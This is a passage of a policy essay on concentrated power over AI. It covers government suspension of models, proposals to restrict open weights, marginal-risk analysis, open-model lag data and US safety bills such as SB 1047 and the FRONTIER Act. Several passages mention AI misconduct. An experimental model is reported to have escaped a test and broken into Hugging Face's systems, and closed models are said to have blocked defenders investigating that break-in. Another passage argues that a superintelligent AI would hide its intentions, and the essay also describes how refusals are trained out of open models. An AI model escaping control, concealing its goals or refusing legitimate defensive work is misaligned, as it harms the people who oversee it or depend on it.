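Project Glasswing did reasonably well by this standard. Its partners included Microsoft and Google, which builds competing models, and a British government institute tested the model. A seven-month lead on hacking tests, with GPT-5.5 not far behind, is also far from the dominance a coup would need. But the partners used the model on Anthropic's terms and could not run it without the company's cooperation. Their lack of independence was clear on 12 June, when every customer lost access to two models in one evening because of a single letter. Anthropic's other models and its rivals' models kept working, which is a good argument for the paper's advice to use several suppliers.

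The company's restriction gave its first partners nine weeks before anything similar went on general sale, plus some further time when only vetted users had the model without its usual safeguards. The partners used that time, though nobody has published how many of the 10,000 flaws they fixed before June. The benefit of the government's nineteen-day restriction is much harder to judge. It led Anthropic to make some promises, but there is no public evidence that it prevented an attack, and it kept the model from defenders as well as attackers.

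The government's concentrated power may also last longer than the restrictions did. A company loses its lead when rivals catch up, but a secret power to approve models applies to each new one. The framework also lets the government use a model for up to 30 days before the public can. This helps with testing, but it is a form of exclusive access, which would matter far more for a model that could run a coup than for one that can find flaws in FFmpeg. The Atlantic Council proposes limits that would make the government's power easier to monitor. Officials who wanted to suspend a widely used model would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to committees in both houses of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless they produced new evidence.

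## Proposals to restrict open-weight models

When the Commerce Department objected to Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic switched the model off for every customer that evening. Nobody can do that to an open-weight model, because users run their own copies. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international agreement against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. American officials have also considered stopping companies from using Chinese open-weight models, which are the best available. Critics fear that such restrictions would leave AI in the hands of a few companies and governments and deprive defenders of tools they need.

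### What a developer gives up

A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor for misuse, ban customers, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these powers when it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute.

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reported that Hugging Face already offered thousands of "uncensored" versions of open-weight models. People had made hundreds of them from gpt-oss, whose release OpenAI had delayed for extra safety tests. Some other models refuse little to begin with. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai,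 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Researchers are trying to erase dangerous knowledge from models or make them resist tampering, but critics say these methods either weaken useful abilities or are too easy to get around.

Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, doubts that the power to withdraw a model is very useful. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), he argues that a company can cut off only its own customers, and that the attackers people fear were never customers. The second claim is too strong, since Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop attacks, which would be pointless if no attacker ever opened an account. But an attacker who loses access to a closed model can turn to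 the best open one, so safeguards on closed models protect people only against what open models can't yet do.

### Howard's warning about control

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI models, argued against restriction in July 2023, when licensing AI developers was a popular idea. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) warned that strict licensing and surveillance would probably fail or backfire, "concentrating power in unsustainable ways", and might undo some of what society gained from the Enlightenment.

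Howard argues that a general-purpose model is more like a computer or a pen than a finished product. Its developer can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it, so a law that demands such a guarantee in effect decides who may have the model. The companies that build models and the governments that supervise them would keep full access, while everyone else would get a limited version through an account. If AI is as powerful as the supporters of licensing believe, those with full access would gain enormous power over everyone else, and other people would have a strong motive to steal the models or seize control of them. Howard would rather regulate harmful uses and support open development, so that many people can study the dangers and work on defences.

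The argument gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful, so it is hard for people who expect superintelligence to dismiss. But greater power also makes it more dangerous for everyone to have the model, so the argument doesn't show whether restricting or releasing it is safer.

An incident in 2026 supports Howard's point about defenders. An experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, the closed models it tried blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. A safeguard may not be able to distinguish examining an attack from planning one, because the two can look much alike. Programmes that give approved defenders fuller access, such as the one Anthropic opened in October, should help, but only if the victim joined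 before the attack.

It is less clear whether open weights prevent a dangerous concentration of power. They give the public models roughly as capable as those the leading companies were selling a few months earlier. This access makes it hard for a company to charge whatever it likes, or for a government to cut a country off from AI entirely. It offers much less protection against the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe, in which a few people use unreleased AI to build still better AI.

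The largest open models are also difficult to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who use such a model will rent it from a cloud company, though they can choose among several.

### A test of what open weights add

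A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen adds little danger if any university library has the same explanation. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in a paper called *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the extra risk beyond what people could already do with closed models, web searches and other existing tools. Their test has six steps:

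1. Describe the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Work out how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence of how much open models add.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier research on misuse had skipped some of the steps needed to show how much open models added to threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

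In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little marginal risk of criminals finding software flaws and breaking into computers. Criminals already had fuzzers and other automatic tools, and defenders could use the same tools on their own code first. There was little evidence that open models helped attackers much, and defenders could use those models too. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American government agency, reached a similar conclusion about open weights in general. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions but did not rule them out for later, and it advised the government to keep monitoring the risks and be ready to act.

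The evidence at the fourth step has since changed. British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated company-network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models. In 41 tasks involving flaws in the software behind Chrome, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20.

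When Firefox's developers publish a security fix, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong before users receive the update. By October a newer, more capable open model, GLM-5.3, could turn such fixes into working exploits. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used it to exploit six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The exploits let an attacker copy files from the computer of a user who visited a malicious web page.

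Nathan Lambert's newsletter signed an open letter supporting open weights that July. Before "Black October", a wave of announcements about critical flaws in widely used software, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model in April. Lambert thought GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and a month after its release there was little sign of unusual harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this view but admits to being nervous about it. An exploit is only one step in an attack, and the hacker still has to get people to visit a page that carries it. The wave is weak evidence about open weights, because defenders look for flaws too, and both sides also use closed models.

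The 2024 answer on hacking is therefore out of date. Open models now give attackers cheap help that older tools did not, though defenders can respond, such as by delivering fixes to users as soon as the code is public. Organisations that are slow to install updates, such as power station operators, are most at risk.

For biology, there is less evidence of what open models add, but the fifth step is more worrying. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks, as it was on hacking. Doing well on such tasks is far from making a weapon. But a software company can fix a flaw in days, while developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes far longer. A government might therefore reasonably restrict a model for biological reasons on weaker evidence than it would require for hacking.

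The test also has a weakness when developers apply it to successive releases. OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss partly because it was not "substantially" more dangerous than models that already existed. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard shifts with each release. Suppose each release increases the number of people capable of an attack by 10%, and everyone considers that acceptable. After eight releases the number has more than doubled, although no single developer added much. Comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, or setting an absolute limit on what an open model may do, would avoid the problem.

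### How far behind the open models are

The time that open models take to catch up with closed ones is roughly the length of Toner's adaptation buffer.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a general index of ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the gap over several months on a different general index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses an index of cybersecurity tests, and AISI compares models on its own hacking tasks.

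| Measurement | Ability tested | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 6 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
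| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, several tests combined | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the variation in the measured lag comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model appeared in those 29 days. A measurement taken just after a major open release will therefore be smaller than one taken just before the next.

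The ability tested matters more, because an open model can be close to the frontier in general and still trail in a skill where closed models have just improved sharply. Hacking ability jumped in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its July result did not show whether open models would soon match that jump. Long attacks also require a model to keep to a plan over many steps, which may be why GLM-5.2 did worse on them than on short tasks. AISI gives the longer lag on these attacks less weight because it has fewer tests of them.

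Public tests may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found that they lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers train open models, deliberately or not, on material close to the public tests. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use. The leading companies have stronger models they haven't released, so the full gap between their models and those everyone can download is greater than three months.

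On AISI's hacking tests, the lag has shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. The overall lag shows no steady trend. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate of 5–22 months, depending on the task, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

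### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

By July 2026, Washington was openly discussing limits on Chinese open models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla and Hugging Face. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Google, Amazon, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Microsoft's later copy of the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

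The letter admits that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in open models, and that if everyone relies on a few closed models, a failure in one would affect everyone. It asks the government to give startups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

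Many of the letter's signatories would profit from open-weight models. Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and startups want to avoid the prices that frontier developers charge. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open models. The two positions are compatible, since the letter accepts that the risks are real, but they show that signing commits a company to very little.

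Dario Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic published a few days later. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop misuse, because hackers and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He said such a ban also would not stop an authoritarian government from training a powerful model in secret and giving it only to its army.

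Amodei wants three other measures. He wants America to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. He also wants it to crack down on large-scale distillation, the training of a model on a better model's answers, which he thinks lets Chinese companies get within a few months of the frontier with relatively few chips. Finally, he wants safety tests to be required before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, an editorial in India's Hindustan Times, observes that these measures favour companies that already own a lot of computing power, such as Anthropic.

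The statement doesn't specify what should happen to an open model that fails the tests. If its developer may publish it anyway, the tests offer little protection. If not, the policy bans the most dangerous open models, but not all open models. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that this choice is unavoidable, because no law can both deal with catastrophic risks and let anyone publish any model.

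Amodei also disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, mainly because of biology. The letter's example is cybersecurity, where a model that finds a flaw can often help fix it. Both could be right, in which case a single rule for all open models would suit neither biology nor cybersecurity.

### Whether one country could ban them

An American law against publishing the weights of powerful models would do almost nothing to stop attackers as long as Chinese developers keep publishing theirs. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so attackers would lose a model worse than one they can already download. Ergo scores about as well on Raschka's general index as Fable 5 did in June, when the government cut off foreign users. The index doesn't measure hacking specifically, but it shows how quickly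 a general advantage disappears.

Officials could instead forbid American businesses to use Chinese models, but this would be expensive. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The law would also have to define a Chinese model. Anysphere built its own coding model on top of an earlier version of Kimi, and many other American companies modify open models. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a modified copy hosted in Europe.

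Fear of an AI catastrophe is not the main motive for this proposal. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares them to the cheap Chinese telecoms equipment that American networks installed and later had to remove at great expense. The committee worries about dependence on China and hidden security problems, and its first recommendation is to build an American alternative. Uren finds the report vague about the security risks but agrees with that recommendation. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes encouraging such models by offering companies antitrust protection in return for open releases.

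A third approach is to act before anyone publishes the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, since a developer without enough of them can't train a frontier model. If Amodei is right about distillation, preventing it would also lengthen the lag, without making any published model illegal. Neither measure would recall models already in circulation, and both would become less effective as training costs fall.

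Other countries have much to lose from a broad ban. Japan's largest model, Rakuten AI 3.0, received government funding and turned out to be built on China's DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. If America stopped publishing weights and pressed its allies to reject Chinese ones, these countries would have to rent closed models from American companies. The order against Fable 5 showed how suddenly foreign customers can lose access to such models. Many countries would probably keep using Chinese models instead, so an American ban might give China more influence over the world's AI while doing little for safety.

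A restriction would work much better if China joined it. Xi Jinping has encouraged open-source AI without conditions, but China's planning ministry has tied it to compliance rules, and its standards body has begun drafting rules for releasing open models. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons is possible because an epidemic would threaten China too. A narrow agreement not to publish models above a certain threshold of biological risk would leave almost all open models legal. It would concentrate much less power than the licensing that Howard feared, though someone would still have to set the threshold and test models against it.

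### Why some who fear AI leave open models alone

Supporters of open weights sometimes suspect that the AI safety movement is behind the proposed bans. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander reports that most AI safety organisations, like him, have stayed quietly neutral. He doesn't expect open weights to be sustainable in the long run, but he thinks campaigning against them now would use up political goodwill and still fail.

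Alexander argues that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly once one begins, so early action is worth the political difficulty only when the first disaster would come too late to learn from. He thinks superintelligent AI meets this condition because it would hide its intentions until it could win, while criminal hacking would do visible damage long before it put civilisation at risk. He finds bioterrorism more frightening, but expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and thinks even a small AI-assisted attack would send governments into a panic. He admits that AI might improve so fast that no attack happens in between.

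Another problem with waiting is that after the first attack, a government could ban new releases and stop cloud companies from hosting the model, but attackers would still have their copies. Waiting works only if the models already released by then can't be used to cause a catastrophe. That seems likely for hacking, but for biology it depends on how quickly models' abilities are growing when the first attack comes.

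Some people who want frontier AI stopped regard open models as a distraction. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the main danger is AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it. In danielms's view, current open models aren't capable enough to do that, and the people who download them lack the enormous computing power required. danielms therefore favors stopping frontier development, which doesn't require banning open weights. The writer has an interest in this conclusion because they work for a company that serves open-weight models. Alexander, who doesn't have that interest, makes a similar point about computing power. He objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he assumed at the time that anyone with the model could improve it.

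The word "immediate" matters, though, because if the leading closed developers stopped and everyone else continued, the best open models would match today's public closed models within a few months. The companies making the open models would then be the frontier developers, and a halt would have to cover them too, before they published anything that others could build on.

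## Safety laws and who bears their cost, from SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

An AI safety law can reduce competition without banning any model. If every developer has to pay for tests, lawyers and auditors, the richest can most easily afford them, and the companies already at the frontier may end up with fewer rivals. Opponents of these laws often predict this result, and some suspect that the big companies intend it.

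### Baptists and bootleggers

The suspicion draws on a theory from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A company gains a great deal from a rule that keeps competitors out, so it pays lobbyists to get one, while each customer loses so little that few bother to find out why. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

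Safety rules can attract both sincere supporters and people who profit from them. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both liked laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws stopped their legal competitors from selling that day. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who believe AI is dangerous, and his bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that protected them from startups and open-source software. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought they had after the 2008 financial crisis, when reforms aimed at the largest banks left those banks larger. Andreessen's firm invests in startups that such rules might hurt.

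Something like this coalition now exists. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, says large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits. But Baptists and bootleggers can also agree on a good rule, so their agreement doesn't show that a rule shuts anyone out.

Suppose a law costs each developer $2 million a year. That is 4% of a small company's $50 million budget but only 0.02% of a large company's $10 billion budget. If the law exempts companies that spend less than $100 million, the small company pays nothing and the law slightly favours it. The burden is then heaviest, relative to budget, for companies just above the threshold, which lose about 2% of their budgets. If the threshold were $1 billion, companies just above it would lose only 0.2%.

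Exemptions can also discourage growth. Many French labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many firms just below that size, suggesting that some stayed small to avoid the rules. An AI company is unlikely to hold its spending at $999 million to save $2 million, but it might if spending more meant long delays or heavy liability.

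### California's first attempt

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, protect the model's weights from theft and be able to shut down every copy they controlled. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. From 2026, they would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

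The state's attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. A first violation that hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30%. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the first penalty could reach $10 million. Myrow reports in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* that Andrew Ng, a former Google executive who teaches at Stanford, said developers of a general-purpose technology couldn't know what the bill required of them, and that it would generate legal fees without making AI safer.

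A startup with a $50 million budget could not have trained a model that the bill covered. But startups also build on other companies' open-weight models, so the bill could still hurt them if it discouraged those companies from publishing. Anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a covered model became responsible for the result. Below that sum, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that modified versions didn't cause critical harm. Meta couldn't control what strangers did with its published Llama models, and critics feared that it would stop publishing its best ones, leaving startups without them. Amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but nobody knew how much care a court would consider reasonable.

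Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. One of his main objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, a limit that protected small developers. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.

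### Who wanted SB 1047 and who didn't

If SB 1047 had been a gift to the leading companies, they were slow to recognise it.

| Company or investor | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, and said frontier AI needed federal rules instead |
| Google | Opposed |
| Meta | Opposed |
| Andreessen Horowitz (venture capital) | Opposed |
| Y Combinator (startup investor) | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
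| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Supported |

Capture theory would predict opposition from the two startup investors, since they back the companies that a protective rule would hurt, but not from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Those three companies could easily have afforded the audits, and would have gained most from a law that kept others out.

This doesn't completely rule out that the bill favored large AI companies. A company may oppose a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself because the rule still exposes it to lawsuits. Meta also had a particular reason to object, as the main American publisher of open-weight models. Musk's support is hard to interpret, because xAI was trying to catch up with OpenAI but would have had to obey the same law.

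OpenAI's record suggests that large companies want mild, uniform rules more than they want barriers to entry. In 2023 it advocated licensing powerful frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A year later it opposed a state bill that included penalties but no licensing. By November 2026 it was backing the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would override state safety laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

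California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ calculations to publish a safety framework and follow it. Smaller developers of such models have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about them and reporting serious incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. It dropped SB 1047's compulsory audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Anthropic endorsed it. The law could hardly protect anyone from competition, because a startup can earn hundreds of millions of dollars before the main duties apply.

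### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a much larger federal law, the Great American AI Act. In July its safety rules became a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which sorts developers into tiers. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. The dollar amounts in the table cover the previous three years.

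| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; get a yearly audit; register with the government |
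| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Pay for continuing review by a licensed assessor |

The smallest company in the middle tier spends about $333 million a year on development, so compliance costs of $2 million would take 0.6% of that budget, and costs of $20 million would take 6%. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so extending the heavier duties to small companies would require a new law.

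But the lowest tier has no minimum budget, which may revive the worry about modified open models. The bill counts both the original training and any later changes when determining whether a model exceeds 10²⁶ calculations. A startup that adapted somebody else's very large open model might therefore count as having trained a frontier model. It would have to publish a report and promptly disclose serious incidents. Those duties are tolerable, but the fines run up to $1 million a day. A minimum budget like the $10 million floor in SB 1047 would solve the problem.

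The yearly audit checks whether a middle-tier company has followed its own framework. A top-tier company's licensed assessor has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The assessor must report at least every six months and alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

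The Secretary could then suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new written finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring ten years in prison. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, but a court could hear only constitutional objections until there was a final order. This part of the bill is the most open to favouritism, because a Secretary could repeat the nineteen-day suspension of Fable 5 without a judge ever weighing the evidence.

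The bill limits that danger. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days, and final orders would be public. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, though an official who gave a different reason might avoid this rule.

The July bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office identifies the laws in question as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The June draft's pre-emption was far broader but would have expired after three years, while the July bill's has no end date. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade groups, the Business Software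 Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO objected to its pre-emption. A single national rule also saves small companies from following dozens of state laws, so industry support for pre-emption isn't proof of capture, though it can become capture if the national rule is weaker than the ones it replaces.

The version Trahan released in December removes much of that concern, because it no longer overrides stronger state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes Politico's account of the revision in progress, according to which the bill would also require more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill sets no binding federal safety standards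 and that Obernolte had not joined it by 4 December. If the companies that backed the July bill lose interest in this one, that will suggest that pre-emption was what they wanted.

### Running out of assessors

Even a law that exempts small firms could protect the leading companies by requiring a service that is in short supply. Few people know how to judge whether a frontier model is safe, and many of them work for the companies that would be assessed. The FRONTIER Act would license only assessors that are independent of the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a blueprint for similar federal rules, warns that outside audits rely on methods that don't yet exist. Representative Josh Gottheimer has said that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's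 *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, so the biggest customers are all looking for auditors at the same time.

The bill's drafters partly foresaw this. No company in the top tier has to hire an assessor until a year after the government first licenses one that can take a client. But a single assessor with room for one client would start that one-year period for every company in the tier, and a company that reached the tier later would have only 90 days. Suppose the licensed assessors can serve six companies in total, five incumbents have already signed up, and two challengers reach the top tier in the same year. One challenger will find nobody to hire and could face fines of up to $365 million a year, about 11% of the $3.3 billion a year that the smallest company in the tier spends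 on development.

The middle tier doesn't get even this protection. Its audits begin a year after the bill becomes law, whether or not enough auditors exist. The same maximum fine would exceed the smallest company's whole development budget, though a court would probably not impose it on a company that had tried and failed to find an auditor. The shortage should also be milder, because these auditors need no licence and checking whether a company kept its promises is easier than judging whether the promises were adequate.

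Europe's medical device industry has had such a shortage. A 2017 law required manufacturers to get new certificates from approved private bodies, but too few bodies qualified in time. By October 2022, the approved bodies had received about 8,000 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates. The European Union postponed the deadlines by several years, partly because small manufacturers were struggling to find a body that would take them.

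A shortage of assessors under the FRONTIER Act would do less damage, because a developer doesn't need an assessor's approval to release a model and could keep selling while it looked for one. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act requires approval before release and relies on outside verifiers, so a queue for verifiers could keep a challenger's model off the market. Gottheimer's own bill requires a government review before release, but it sensibly lets the company go ahead if the government misses its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension.

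Congress could adopt the idea in the FRONTIER Act by suspending the duty for any company that shows no licensed assessor will take it as a client. The bill currently has no remedy for a shortage of assessors. It only calls for a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, on whether there are enough assessors and what stops new ones from entering the market.

If there are many assessors, a company could choose the most lenient one. Before 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the ratings turned out far too generous. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the model of licensing private verifiers, argues that competition will improve their methods, since the government can revoke the licence of any verifier whose work fails in practice. The government can also order a second assessment at any time. These powers should help,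 though revoking a licence after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent it. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, co-published a paper in September warning of capture and "regulatory moats".

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require safety frameworks, public reports and independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. It differs mainly in who could stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to halt one, and it would have to ask a federal judge. It could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come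 from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

Many safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of fearing enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against anyone. Charlie Bullock of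 the Institute for Law & AI thought the bill was "pretty reasonable" and better than what other frontier companies had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns.

Bullock also offered a defence of the weaker powers. Someone who takes the danger seriously might still not trust the current government to use emergency orders fairly. Anthropic has particular reason not to, since the Commerce Department switched off its two best models in June without going to court. Court review would protect both Anthropic and its rivals from such treatment. But it takes time, and the draft's threshold would stop officials from acting against a model that was clearly unsafe but not yet an imminent threat.

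Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the section on state laws so that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating companies' ability to shut down their models. Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and considers it better than a full defence of the draft but still unacceptable.

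The episode doesn't fit Andreessen's story very well. His bootleggers want strict rules that their rivals can't afford, while critics complained that Anthropic's rules were too lenient. Stigler's broader theory can explain both, because an industry can also benefit from a weak law that displaces stronger ones. The loudest objections also came from the Baptists, whom Andreessen expected to be naive. They read the bill within days and got the company to promise changes.

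### What privacy and drug laws did to competition

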